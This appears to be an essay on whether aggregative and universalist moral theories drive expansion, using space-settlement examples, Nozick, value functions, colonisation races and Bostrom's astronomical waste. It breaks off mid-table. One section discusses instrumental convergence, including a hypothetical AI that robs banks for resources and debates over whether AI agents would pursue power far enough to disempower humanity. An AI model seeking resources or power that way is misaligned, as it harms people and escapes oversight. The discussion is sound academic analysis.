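# Whether Aggregative and Universalist Moral Theories Are Inherently Expansionist

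## What it means to call a moral view expansionist

An expansionist moral view gives the people who hold it a standing reason to bring more resources, or more adherents, under its direction. The label most readily fits aggregative and universalist views. Aggregative views determine the value of an outcome by combining the well-being of the individuals in it, for example by adding it up. Universalist views are meant to be true of, or binding on, everyone. If one happy life is good, another seems good too, however many there already are. Similarly, if a teaching is true for everyone, something seems wrong as long as anyone doesn't know it. Does either thought commit a person to expansion, and are rules that limit expansion unfair to people who think this way?

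Suppose a group of settlers can reach other stars and believes that each additional happy life makes the universe better. They plan to fill every unclaimed star system with as many happy lives as its matter and energy can support, without taking anything that already has an owner. Their neighbours, content with the few systems they have, propose a limit. They might ask for a rate limit on how many systems the group settles per century, an extent cap on how much it may ever hold, or only a non-encroachment rule, which forbids taking what others already hold. The settlers can accept a non-encroachment rule at once, since they never planned to take what others hold. They object to a rate limit or a cap because they would give up most of what they hoped to achieve, while the neighbours would give up nothing they wanted. The neighbours may answer that this is only because the settlers want so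 much, and that nobody else has to accommodate them.

### Aggregation without universalism, and the reverse

The settlers are total utilitarians, who hold that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains a greater sum of well-being. Their view combines two separable commitments, aggregation and a particular population axiology, which is a theory that ranks outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, an essay on whether it is good to prevent human extinction, adopts both. It adds up welfare across beings however far in the future they live, and it counts each additional being as good if its welfare is positive and bad if its welfare is negative. Someone could instead add up welfare only across the people who will exist anyway, and give no weight to creating more. That person's view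 would also be aggregative, but they would care about empty star systems only so far as settling them helped those people.

An aggregative view also need not claim to bind everyone. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will come to agree about what is good, describes a simple subjectivism on which one outcome is morally better than another if and only if the person judging prefers it. A subjectivist who prefers larger sums of happiness ranks outcomes exactly as the settlers do, but has no grounds for calling someone with other preferences mistaken.

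The American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick provides an example of the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that he held that every individual has certain rights prior to any government or contract, and denied that gains in some lives can outweigh a sacrifice in another. No sum of benefits overrides these rights. They also give believers little reason to expand, because they are rights against interference, which a person who owns nothing and converts nobody can fully respect. A believer might want to police them across the galaxy, but that requires a further premise about enforcement.

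A view can be expansionist without being aggregative or universalist. Forethought points out that purely selfish preferences can be linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources can produce twice the value at any scale. One person might want to own ever more galaxies as collector's items, and another might want ever more shrines to their own image, knowing that the shrines benefit nobody. Neither is adding up anyone's well-being or claiming that their values bind other people, but both would compete with the settlers for every star.

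### What grows, and by what means

What a growing group gains is distinct from how it gains it. The settlers want resources. They have no direct interest in whether the inhabitants of their new worlds believe in total utilitarianism, and would be satisfied with a galaxy of happy people who had never heard of it. Followers of a missionary religion, who consider it a duty to spread their teaching to outsiders, want more adherents and may be content to stay poor. Rule over others is separate from both, since a government can rule people who reject its creed and keep their own property, and a whole population can adopt a creed without coming under the rule of those who spread it.

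Even settling what nobody owns, which looks like the most innocent means of expansion, can give others a grievance. Nozick, following John Locke, held that a person has a just complaint against otherwise proper acquisitions if they leave her worse off on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this protection is modest. The baseline is something like how well she would have fared had everything stayed in common, and acquirers who leave her worse off than that need only compensate her and may keep what they took. By that standard, the neighbours could demand compensation if the settlement of the sky left them worse off, but they could not demand half the sky merely because it was filling up.

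A group can expand surprisingly far by buying what it wants. In an example from Forethought, a multi-millionaire wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls a small fraction of the world's wealth but may still end up with most of the coins, because each seller prefers his money, though some museums and sentimental owners hold out. A group can also expand by persuasion, which wins adherents and sometimes their property. People who save more or have more children can come to hold a larger share of the world without dealing with outsiders at all. Force can bring in nearly anything except sincere belief. Much of the moral alarm about expansion is about force, and an objection that still applies when a group has only settled, bought, persuaded and saved is an objection to its size.

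### Nozick's three utopians

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) sorted utopians by what they would do about people who disagree with them. Imperialistic utopians accept forcing everyone into one pattern of community. Missionary utopians hope to persuade everyone to live in one pattern but will not force anyone. Existential utopians hope only that their favoured pattern will exist and be viable, so that those who want to live by it can.

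Nozick considered how people with each of these attitudes would respond to his framework for utopia, in which people found, join and leave communities as they choose, and no community may impose its vision on outsiders. A community can be as strict as it likes internally, even holding all property in common or restricting which books circulate, so long as its members joined freely. The main job of any central authority is to enforce the framework, for example by preventing communities from "invading and seizing others". Existential utopians can support all this wholeheartedly. Missionaries support it too, since they want only voluntary adherents, though they take no special pleasure in the variety it permits. Imperialists oppose it as long as some people disagree with them.

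In the terms of the settlers' quarrel, the framework is a non-encroachment rule with no rate limit or extent cap. A community that won over every human being by argument and example would break none of its rules, and Nozick expressly allowed that a single pattern would result if everyone chose it. The settlers fit his scheme awkwardly. They behave like existential utopians toward other people, since they force nobody and don't need to convert anybody, but they intend to take everything that is left. Nozick was classifying attitudes to people who already live in some other way, so his scheme doesn't cover empty galaxies.

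Bader argues in *The framework for utopia* that Nozick's framework excludes imperialistic behaviour but permits imperialistic communities, in reply to the worry that ruling out the imperialist's methods takes sides. Imperialists may found a community, govern it on their own principles and go on wishing that everyone else lived under them. Bader concedes part of a complaint by an earlier critic, Fowler, that any overarching arrangement imposes its ideals on people who would have preferred a different one. But he claims that Nozick's arrangement is compatible with satisfying everybody's preferences about their own community. Preferences about how other people live can conflict, so that satisfying one person's rules out satisfying another's, and missionaries will therefore never be fully content while anyone remains unconverted.

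This works well for people whose ideal is mainly a way of living together. It works less well for the settlers, because almost all their hopes concern lives other than their own, yet by Bader's test they achieve their utopia once they have one well-run planet.

Nozick may also be unable to exclude imperialists without a moral premise, as he wanted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he could appeal to ignorance. Nobody knows which communities suit people best, so sensible utopians have reason to let people try many of them, and coercion cuts the trial short. It then raises the objection that an unrestricted contest would be even more informative, since it would also show which communities can defend themselves. Bader instead derives the exclusion from the idea of utopia as the world that is best for each person in it. But an imperialist can decline to aim at such a world,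 and so can a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being.

### Three senses of "inherently"

People who call a view inherently expansionist may be making claims of very different strength. The strongest claim is that the theory's content alone requires expansion, whatever the world is like. The galaxy collector's creed meets this standard. A missionary religion very nearly meets it, because its doctrine includes a duty to spread, but that duty ends if no outsiders remain.

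A weaker claim is that a theory's content requires expansion given certain facts. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by their total well-being and contains nothing about territory. It supports settling space only on the further assumptions that people can do so, that the matter and energy there can support lives, and that those lives would be good on balance. On its own assumptions, *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* concludes that nearly all the expected value or disvalue of a future with humanity comes from scenarios in which humans or their successors colonise space, because the colonisable universe seems so large. The possibility of disvalue matters because, if those lives were likely to be miserable, the same theory would give its holders a reason not to settle space.

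Imperialism can depend on facts in the same way. In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick reconstructs the reasoning of a utopian who could never accept the framework. The utopian believes that one pattern of life is best for everyone, including the corrupt, but that corrupt people will not choose it and, as an unfortunate matter of fact, there is no way to make them uncorrupt. So somebody will have to impose the pattern forever. Without this pessimism about human nature, the argument for permanent force fails, even if the utopian still believes in one best pattern.

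In the loosest sense, a moral view is expansionist if expansion would serve its ends. An order of monks sworn to preserve one valley may want funds, allies and a belt of land around it, but will stop wanting more once the valley is safe. In a short 1978 magazine essay, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Nozick asked what share of adults would choose socialist community if they also had a reasonably attractive alternative. He took Israel's kibbutzim as a good instance of such a choice, and noted that around six percent of adult Israelis had opted for them. He speculated that socialists are tempted to impose their vision on everyone because they sense that too few people will volunteer. Whether or not he was right, the same explanation could apply to any unpopular movement that needs numbers, whatever its creed. If "inherently expansionist" means only this, it describes nearly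 every view that anyone has tried to put into practice, and is no special charge against aggregative or universalist ones.

### The argument that limits discriminate

The settlers' case against a cap comes down to two premises and two inferences:

1. The view values every further unit of what it seeks, be it star systems or converts.
2. The view has no internal stopping point, no amount at which its holders would have enough by their own lights.
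3. Any limit on expansion therefore sets the view back more than it sets back other views.
4. So limits on expansion discriminate against the view.

The same premises can also support the other side. A nervous neighbour might argue that a cap is necessary because the appetite for more is endless.

Some critics deny premise 1, that every further unit has value. A total utilitarian may object that well-being is what has value, and that a star system matters only if the factual assumptions about settlement hold. Those who add up the welfare only of people who will exist anyway go further, because on their view a new happy life adds nothing. Universalist rights like Nozick's can bind everyone without implying that each new believer is a gain.

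Others accept that more is always better but dispute premise 2, that there is no stopping point. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, which compares ethical views by how hard they make it to reach a near-ideal future, classes risk-neutral total utilitarianism as unbounded because enough happy people can produce any quantity of value. On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling that no amount of resources can pass, so the remaining gains eventually become too small to be worth fighting over. Moral limits on means can also create a stopping point. For example, a missionary who counts only free conversions has to stop when someone firmly refuses.

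Critics can also grant the unlimited appetite but reject step 3, the inference to a heavier burden. Forethought imagines people with common-sense ethical views turning the Milky Way into their utopia while total utilitarians occupy all the other accessible galaxies. Each group then has a future very close to the best possible by its own standards. The limit on the total utilitarians deprives them of one galaxy out of a vast number. On this view, how much a limit burdens someone depends on where it is set, and it may most thwart the collector, who has no interest in anyone's well-being.

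The remaining critics accept that the cap burdens the settlers more, but deny step 4, that this amounts to discrimination. A speed limit also burdens people in a hurry more than others without discriminating against them. These critics would ask whether the neighbours drew up the cap because of the settlers' creed or for a reason that would apply to anyone who set out to fill the sky.

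## Why some goals demand ever more resources

The argument that limits discriminate starts from a view with no stopping point, and a group can lack one for different reasons. The settlers want more star systems because every system means more happy lives. A garrison with a modest aim may want more because it never feels quite safe. A region of space can fill with expanders even though nobody there judged expansion to be good, because those who paused fell behind. Only the settlers' reason comes from the content of their moral view.

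### How value grows with resources

Let R be the number of star systems a group controls, and let V(R) be the most value it can produce with them by its own standards. For the settlers V is roughly linear, V = R, so the fiftieth system adds as much as the first. A logarithmic function, V = ln R, also rises without limit, but each doubling adds the same amount, so going from one million systems to two million adds only as much as going from one to two. A bounded function such as V = 1 − e^(−R/k) approaches a ceiling, here 1, and the constant k sets how many systems it takes to get close. With k = 10, ten systems yield 63% of the maximum and fifty yield 99.3%, so all the other systems in the universe could add only the remaining 0.7%.

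The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known linear argument, a 2003 estimate of the value lost by delaying settlement. He also distinguishes resource-insatiable values, which gain about as much from each further unit of resources as from the last, from resource-satiable values, which a limited amount almost fully meets. The logarithmic function fits neither description well, because it has no ceiling but a group that already held a million systems would gain very little from one more.

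The groups differ most clearly in the risks they will accept. A group with fifty systems might be offered a double-or-nothing bet on all of them, which it wins with probability p. A linear group accepts if 100p > 50, or p > 1/2. A bounded group with k = 10 accepts only if p(1 − e^(−10)) > 1 − e^(−5), which simplifies to p > 1/(1 + e^(−5)), or about 99.3%. A logarithmic group refuses unless it is certain to win, because ln R falls without limit as R approaches zero. In a milder bet, the group stakes only half its systems on a fair coin, and we can calculate how large a prize it would need to accept.

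| Value function | Chance of winning that would justify staking all 50 systems to double them | Total holding after a win that would justify staking 25 of them on a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| V = R | more than 50% | more than 75 systems |
| V = ln R | certainty | more than 100 systems |
| V = 1 − e^(−R/10) | more than 99.3% | no number is enough |

The bounded group would turn down the coin toss even if the prize were the rest of the universe. Losing twenty-five systems would take away about 7.5% of the maximum, and winning could add at most 0.7%.

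Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, applies a linear view to a choice between two options. The first guarantees a future in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives in our solar system. The second is a one in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with human extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the gamble is far better. About 10^22 stars are within reach, so a one in 100,000 chance at all of them is worth as much, on average, as 10^17 stars for certain. A person can accept this ranking and still hold that nobody may take such gambles, because the ranking concerns only which prospect is better. Many people, however, take the ranking as a reason to reject linear views.

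### Ceilings that make little difference

Forethought argues that, among moral views that put an upper limit on value, few are views whose holders would eventually have enough resources. The essay sorts views by whether value is bounded and by whether they are "fussy" or "easygoing". It gives extinction a value of 0 and the best future humanity could realistically hope for a value of 1, and calls any future above 0.5 mostly great. It then considers the futures that might come about if people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome. A view is fussy if hardly any of those futures, say fewer than 1%, are mostly great by its standards, and easygoing if many are.

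Linear views are fussy because people could affect some 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation spread across the Milky Way alone would achieve only a 20-billionth of what is possible. Scale is not enough either. According to the essay, the value per unit of resources probably varies enormously between uses, and the very best uses are far better than nearly all the others. If that is right, the settlers may be less relaxed about other people's galaxies than they first appeared, since they might see a galaxy of contented people living as they please as having almost no value.

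For bounded views, much depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, whatever humans add is a tiny part of the total. A short enough stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight, so Forethought concludes that such views are linear in practice. In the double-or-nothing bet, for example, a group with fifty systems needs a 99.3% chance of winning when k is 10, but only a 50.1% chance when k is 10,000.

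This inference doesn't hold for every bounded function. With the exponential formula, value that already exists elsewhere shrinks every possible gain by the same factor, so the required odds don't change. If k is 10 and a billion systems are already flourishing elsewhere, a group with fifty systems will still require a 99.3% chance of success. It behaves like a group with linear values only if k itself is cosmically large. Other bounded functions, such as V = R/(R + k), become closer to linear as the background total grows. Whether a universe-wide ceiling restrains a group therefore depends on the exact function, and moral intuition does little to help us choose one.

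Alternatively, the ceiling might apply only to the difference humanity makes. One solar system could then bring people most of the way to it, so this view seems to limit the demand for more resources. Oddly, though, it can rank one option above another even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value.

The result also depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose it applies the ceiling to the goods and a matching floor to the bads, then adds the two. If one part in 10^22 of a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars has gone wrong, the bad part amounts to about one star system. If one good system is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, one bad system is enough to get halfway to the floor, so the civilisation as a whole falls short of mostly great. People who held this view would have little reason to acquire another star, but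 they would have a strong reason to check whether anything had gone wrong in other people's systems.

The view could instead subtract bads from goods before applying the ceiling. Forethought accepts that this version is probably easygoing, but finds it strange. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly offset by galaxies of happiness, the future would be no better than extinction, yet adding one happy star system would make it mostly great.

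A view can therefore be fussy without demanding ever more resources. The essay makes a fair case that most views set a demanding standard for a near-best future, but only the linear views, and the bounded ones that approximate them, require almost all resources to meet it.

A person who is unsure which view is right may still lean toward the linear one. Forethought imagines someone who gives equal credence to three utilitarian views, one unbounded, one bounded only above, and one bounded above and below. A comfortable but small utopia scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the others, for an average of about 0.53. She would then give up that utopia only for a better than 53% chance of the best future. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views. Forethought finds other methods of comparison more plausible,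 and on those the gap is larger on the unbounded view, so that view has more influence on her choices between hopeful prospects. Forethought draws no strong conclusion, since philosophers have no settled way to compare stakes across moral theories.

### What wealth does to mixed motives

Most people have some wants that can be fully satisfied and others that are insatiable. As they grow richer, they come to spend most of their money on the insatiable wants, even if those wants were weaker at first.

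Suppose a woman's satisfaction is U = a ln c + b g, where c is what she spends on her own comfort and g is what she spends on an aim whose value to her is linear. Let a/b = 100, so that comfort matters far more at the start. An extra unit spent on comfort adds a/c to her satisfaction, which shrinks as c grows, while an extra unit spent on the aim always adds b. She gains more from spending on comfort until c reaches 100, where a/c equals b. Every unit after that goes to the aim.

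Suppose a person spends her first 100 units of resources on comfort and the rest on an aim. With 50 units, she spends nothing on the aim. With 200 she spends half, and with a million she spends 99.99%. If she were a hundred times less devoted to the aim, the threshold would rise from 100 units to 10,000, but she would still spend 99% of her million on it.

Forethought considers whether this reasoning gives grounds to hope that a very rich society would be altruistic. If people care even slightly about making the world better, and that concern is satisfied more slowly than their other desires, it should become more prominent as they grow very rich. The essay accepts this mechanism but questions the conclusion, because nothing in the formula requires g to be altruistic. Besides the galaxies and shrines in the earlier examples, someone could want ever more blissful copies of himself, or value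 2,000 years of personal bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000. Two rivals could also each want grander works of galactic art than the other has, in which case no quantity could satisfy both.

Wealth therefore favours whichever of a person's aims is insatiable, moral or not.

The behavior of rich people today gives the hopeful version little support. By Forethought's figures, the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. They may plan to give later, or they may have selfish aims that are linear. Even a billionaire may still be below the level of wealth that satisfies desires for comfort and status. The giving figure covers only one kind of aim at one level of wealth, so it does not refute the mechanism. But it does suggest that expecting wealth alone to make people generous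 depends on an assumption about what g is.

### Resources as a means to safety

A group can want resources purely as a means to its other goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument well known in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which contends that AI systems with harmless-looking goals may still behave harmfully. His later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), uses the example of a chess-playing robot that cares only about winning as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for books and tutors, so it has a reason to get both, by robbing banks if necessary. It also has a reason to hurry, since it can use resources for longer if it gets them sooner, and rivals cannot claim them first. Most resources are in space, so it has a reason to seek them there too. Omohundro calls such tendencies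 drives, meaning that they operate unless something in the system's goals contradicts them.

The monks sworn to preserve one valley are a better test than the robot, whose goal of playing "as many games as possible" is already insatiable. The monks want the land around the valley only to keep it safe. If they could settle space, they could use distant stars to power computers that look for overlooked threats, or keep a wide belt of star systems as a buffer. Bostrom generalised this point as the instrumental convergence thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) quotes him as saying that certain means raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

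Suppose that with R systems, the monks have a 1 − e^(−R/10) chance of keeping the valley safe, and that acquiring each system means giving up a small fixed amount of value, c, on a scale where the safe valley is worth 1. They should stop when the next system would add less than c, which happens at R = 10 ln(1/(10c)). If c is a millionth of the valley's value, they stop at about 115 systems. If it is a trillionth, they stop at about 253, so making c a million times smaller only slightly more than doubles the number of systems they want.

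The monks would expand without limit only if expansion took no resources and caused no trouble with other people. Self-copying probes might come close to meeting the first condition, since the monks would need only one launch and the probes would build the rest. But a buffer zone that alarms the neighbours may leave the valley less safe than before. By the 253rd system, the monks gain so little from the next one that a small favour from the neighbours would persuade them to leave it alone, though the same favour would not persuade the settlers.

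Philosophers have recently questioned whether the argument supports such broad predictions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents will pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Evidence for the weakest claim does not establish the others, because agents have several goals at once. Omohundro's robot would rob a bank because it cares only about chess. Money would also help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

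Defenders of the strongest claim reply that designers may fail to give an artificial agent the goals they intended. Thorstad agrees that such errors happen, but argues that they would have to be extreme before the agent found it acceptable to disempower humans in pursuit of its goals. He points out that a language model, told to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. An answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act if it controlled real resources, but his logical point doesn't depend on it. The same point applies to human groups. If the monks have vowed not to take other people's land, the usefulness of that land doesn't show that they will take it.

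Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing them at random, with no possible outcome favoured over another, and asks which choices would then be more likely than not. He concludes that the thesis is partly true, but he also proves that no measure of power that could predict these choices ranks every pair of options. Suppose one choice leads to a fleet and another to a library. Each opens possibilities that the other closes, and nobody can say which gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. The difficulty fades as absolute power comes within reach, because someone who can bring about any outcome is at least as well placed as anyone else, whatever the goal. The thesis is therefore little help in predicting how a small order will choose between modest projects, but more help with a group that has a realistic chance of gaining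 control of all of space.

Other critics dispute particular items on the list of useful means. According to Tarsney, Gallow argued in 2024 that some instrumental goals are convergent but that power is not one of them. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their own goals. If they are right, the monks need not use any resources to ensure that their successors still care about the valley, though they would still have a reason to guard it for as long as they themselves cared.

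Omohundro also expects agents to look for better ways of using what they already have, so the search for useful means does not always lead to expansion. An improvement in efficiency takes a one-time effort, brings benefits indefinitely, and gives neighbours no reason to object.

### Races that select for expansion

Competition can produce expansion even among people who did not want it. The economist Robin Hanson worked out an extreme case in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, colonists send out "seeds" that land at "oases" such as stars, grow there for a while, and then launch more seeds. He assumes that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first to arrive keeps each one. He also assumes that colonists' values differ or can diverge, that each colony acts independently, and that the process runs for a long time.

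Each colony at the frontier can expect to found N/A new colonies, where N is the number of seeds it launches and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. Suppose each colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in a hundred arrives, so that N/A is 10. A colony could then launch fewer seeds sooner, or fly them faster and lose more of them, and still leave descendants ahead of everyone else. Other colonies can overtake those descendants in the same way. The competition continues until no colony can spread faster without its line dying out. Frontier colonists therefore end up maximising x/T, where x is the distance and T the time between one generation of colonies and the next, subject to N/A being at least 1. At that point, an average of one seed per colony survives to found a new one.

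Colonists at this frontier spend everything on the race to new stars. A colony that stopped to fill its system with happy lives would launch fewer seeds or launch them later, and its way of life would disappear from the leading edge. Selection therefore favours colonists who use each star as fuel for reaching the next. Total utilitarians would fall behind if they lived by their beliefs, because they want to use the stars they reach to support happy lives.

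Some of Hanson's other results are less bleak than his title suggests. Few colonists remain far behind the frontier, and the colonization wave can leave behind large regions with vast unused resources. In the cases he could prove, selection favors colonists who wait until growth at home has slowed before they launch.

His assumptions leave open several ways to avoid this outcome. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, observes that his colonists travel short distances between settlements, so selection acts over many generations. Expansion by long jumps would involve few generations and use limited resources, so the pressures might differ. The settlers could also postpone their aims, racing as hard as anyone until no unclaimed systems remained and only then creating happy lives. Their probes would need to carry the instruction to do so, but instructions weigh almost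 nothing. If carrying them slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind over a journey of ten billion light years. Because cosmic expansion puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, the race does not last long enough for so small a handicap to matter. Postponement requires patience and faithful copying over immense periods, which machines might manage better than people.

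Coordination is the other way to avoid this outcome. Hanson (2008) argued that the mix of personalities at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Assadi develops this idea in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes it in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, and nobody could decide whether the world should adopt farming.

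Assadi identifies three things that could prevent a repetition: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so great that communities can ignore competitive pressure. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are absent, its probability is at least the probability that all three are absent. Someone who gave each safeguard an even chance, assuming the others had failed, would have to put the probability of an evolutionary future at one in eight or more. The figure depends on these guesses, but it shows that dismissing the danger requires high confidence that at least one safeguard will exist. Present-day experience may be a poor guide, because many practices that look like competitive handicaps survive today, perhaps because technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate them.

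Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, notes that evolution requires only heritable traits that affect rates of reproduction. A single lineage that grows exponentially may therefore be enough to make everyone else compete for resources, including those with no interest in reproducing. If nothing travels faster than light, the space available grows only with the cube of time, so exponential growth eventually outruns it. Schwitzgebel does not assume that the competition will be violent, since evolution often rewards cooperation and might also favour benevolence or good taste.

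Saving can produce a gentler kind of selection. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other consumes enough that its wealth grows at only 3%. After a century the first group is almost seven times as rich as the second, and after five centuries about 15,000 times. Forethought suggests that this could favour altruists, who have a reason to wait if waiting lets them help more people later, and who might also choose to have more children. But it favours anyone patient, including someone who saves to make more copies of himself. It also takes time, so if people divide up the main resources early and permanently, the patient may never get the chance to outgrow the others.

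### Rivals who value growth itself

If the settlers must compete, their competitors' goals matter a great deal. Suppose a rival group wants to cover planets with shrines. For most of the contest, both groups need the same things, namely fast ships, good intelligence and secure bases, so the settlers can copy whatever works for the shrine-builders. Their actions differ only at the end, when the shrine-builders build shrines and the settlers create happy lives. Writers on AI strategy use the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the general hope that good values can always compete in this way.

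The assumption can fail for ordinary reasons. The settlers may refuse to lie or steal. The most effective strategy may involve a lot of suffering, which the settlers count as a loss and the shrine-builders ignore. The settlers may have fragile human beings to protect. A rival that does not care what its descendants value can skip the work of keeping them loyal, and one that never stops to reflect can set off sooner. Agreement is still possible despite these handicaps.

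Suppose the settlers and the shrine-builders can reach a hundred systems between them. If they race, they burn forty as fuel and end up with thirty each. If they agree to move slowly, they waste nothing and take fifty each. Both sides want to use the systems, so both prefer the agreement, and the only problem is whether they can trust each other to keep it.

Unlike the shrine-builders, a group with what some writers call "locust-like" values wants to spread as fast as possible and has no further use for what it reaches. For this group, burning the forty systems was worthwhile because it let the group spread faster. An agreement to slow down would take away what it wants, and the extra twenty systems would not make up for that unless it could burn those too. The settlers therefore have nothing to offer in return for restraint.

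A group devoted to growth might still make some bargains. It might agree not to fight the settlers if fighting would slow it down, or to expand in one direction of the sky and leave another alone. But these agreements would only settle where it grows, and the waste inside its own territory would continue.

"Power maximiser" is a less loaded name than "locust", which implies a mindless pest. A group that spread across interstellar space faster than everyone else would probably need advanced science and minds able to solve new problems. If consciousness comes with that sort of intelligence, there would be a great deal of consciousness in the region the group settled. Cooperation might also survive where it helped the group to grow. But competition might remove everything that made those lives worth living, or fill them with suffering.

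If such a group will not agree to slow down, other people can restrain it only by preventing it from forming or by stopping it before it becomes too strong. This remedy is frightening because somebody would have to monitor what others value and how fast they grow, and that authority could suppress harmless newcomers along with dangerous ones. It could also become a tyranny, or something like a guild that protects its members by keeping everyone else out, though supporters of central control tend to picture a wise version of it. Growth, learning and moral discovery could stop. Assadi similarly warns that attempts to prevent an evolutionary future might fail or create serious risks of their own.

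Whether anyone needs to run those risks depends partly on whether military technology favours defence or attack. If the holder of a star system can defend it with few resources, the neighbours can let a group that values growth use up whatever it reached first, and a non-encroachment rule is enough to protect them. If attackers have the advantage, the neighbours have to build weapons as fast as that group does.

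## Total utilitarianism and the argument from astronomical waste

If every additional happy life makes the universe better, value is lost each year the settlers spend bargaining with their neighbours. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to calculate the loss from delay. He pointed out that stars are already burning with nobody around them, and that an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people whose lives are worth living. He concluded that total utilitarians should care far more about safety than about speed, even though the loss is so large that it seems to favour the greatest possible hurry.

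### Counting the missing lives

Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, which he takes to contain about 10^13 stars. He supposes that future people could be simulated minds running on computers. With advanced nanotechnology, the resources of one star might power 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs roughly 10^17 or fewer. The supercluster could therefore run

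10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

minds at a time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs about 10^38 lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so this comes to some 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

Bostrom adds a second estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could host a person. If 10^10 biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and each second of delay would mean more than 10^13 fewer lives. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10^15, but he says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge.

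To move from the number of lives to their value, he must assume that the lives are worthwhile and that the moral view meets two conditions. It must be aggregative, in the sense that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other happy people exist, and it must not discount welfare merely because it comes later. It need not equate welfare with pleasure, since someone who values friendship, noble character or art would also see an enormous loss, provided the value of those goods keeps adding up.

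Bostrom then relaxes both conditions. A person might partly value diversity, which increases more and more slowly as the population grows. The conclusion can still hold if some significant component of the good is sufficiently aggregative. If only a hundredth of the value of each life adds up without limit, the biological estimate still implies a loss equivalent to 10^11 lives per second. But a component that levels off after one well-populated solar system would not be aggregative enough to support the argument.

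He also allows "some degree" of discounting, and the rate matters greatly. At 1% a year, lives that begin a thousand years from now count for about 1/22,000 of their full value, so their total value is still astronomical. At the same rate, a century's 10^38 lives beginning ten thousand years from now are together worth less than one life today.

### Why safety outranks speed

So far, the argument seems to favour faster technology above nearly everything else. Bringing settlement forward by one second would add at least 10^13 lives, which few charities could match.

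Bostrom then reverses the case for haste by arguing that whether settlement happens matters more than when. Suppose the supercluster could support 10^38 lives per century for a billion years, or 10^45 in total. Raising the probability of settlement by one percentage point would add 10^43 expected lives, as many as would be lost in a delay of 100,000 centuries, or 10 million years. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. People today can realistically change the date only by years or decades, so even a slight effect on the probability is more important, and he reduces the utilitarian's instructions to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

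The number of lives per century cancels out of this comparison, so the settlers and the galaxy collector would reach the same answer with biological humans in place of simulated minds. The answer depends on the fraction of the total that each year of delay destroys. If that fraction is d, and settlement is already likely, raising its probability by one percentage point is worth about 0.01/d years of delay. Bostrom's figure corresponds to a loss of one part in a billion per year. A person who discounted the future at 1% a year would accept only about one year of delay for the same gain in safety. The settlers' patience therefore depends on their refusal to discount the future, which people more often cite as evidence of how demanding the view is.

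Bostrom's definition of "existential risk" covers extinction and any other outcome that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth. If the neighbours confined the settlers to a few systems forever, this could be an existential catastrophe by the settlers' standards, even if nobody died. The maxim therefore requires them to resist a permanent cap on their expansion as well as to be careful about technology.

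### What the settlers lose by waiting

Bostrom's exchange rate is based on a rough figure for how long galaxies last. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates the loss from delay more precisely, using the expansion of space. The volume that something leaving Earth at the speed of light could eventually reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year.

In absolute terms that is about three galaxies a year. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) considers whether this calls for "a grand strategy of haste" and concludes that only the relative loss matters. The table combines his figures for delay with a calculation of the chance of success that would make waiting worthwhile on a linear view. The calculation assumes that an expedition leaving now would have an even chance of success.

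| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Chance of success that would make up for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 50.01% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 50.1% |
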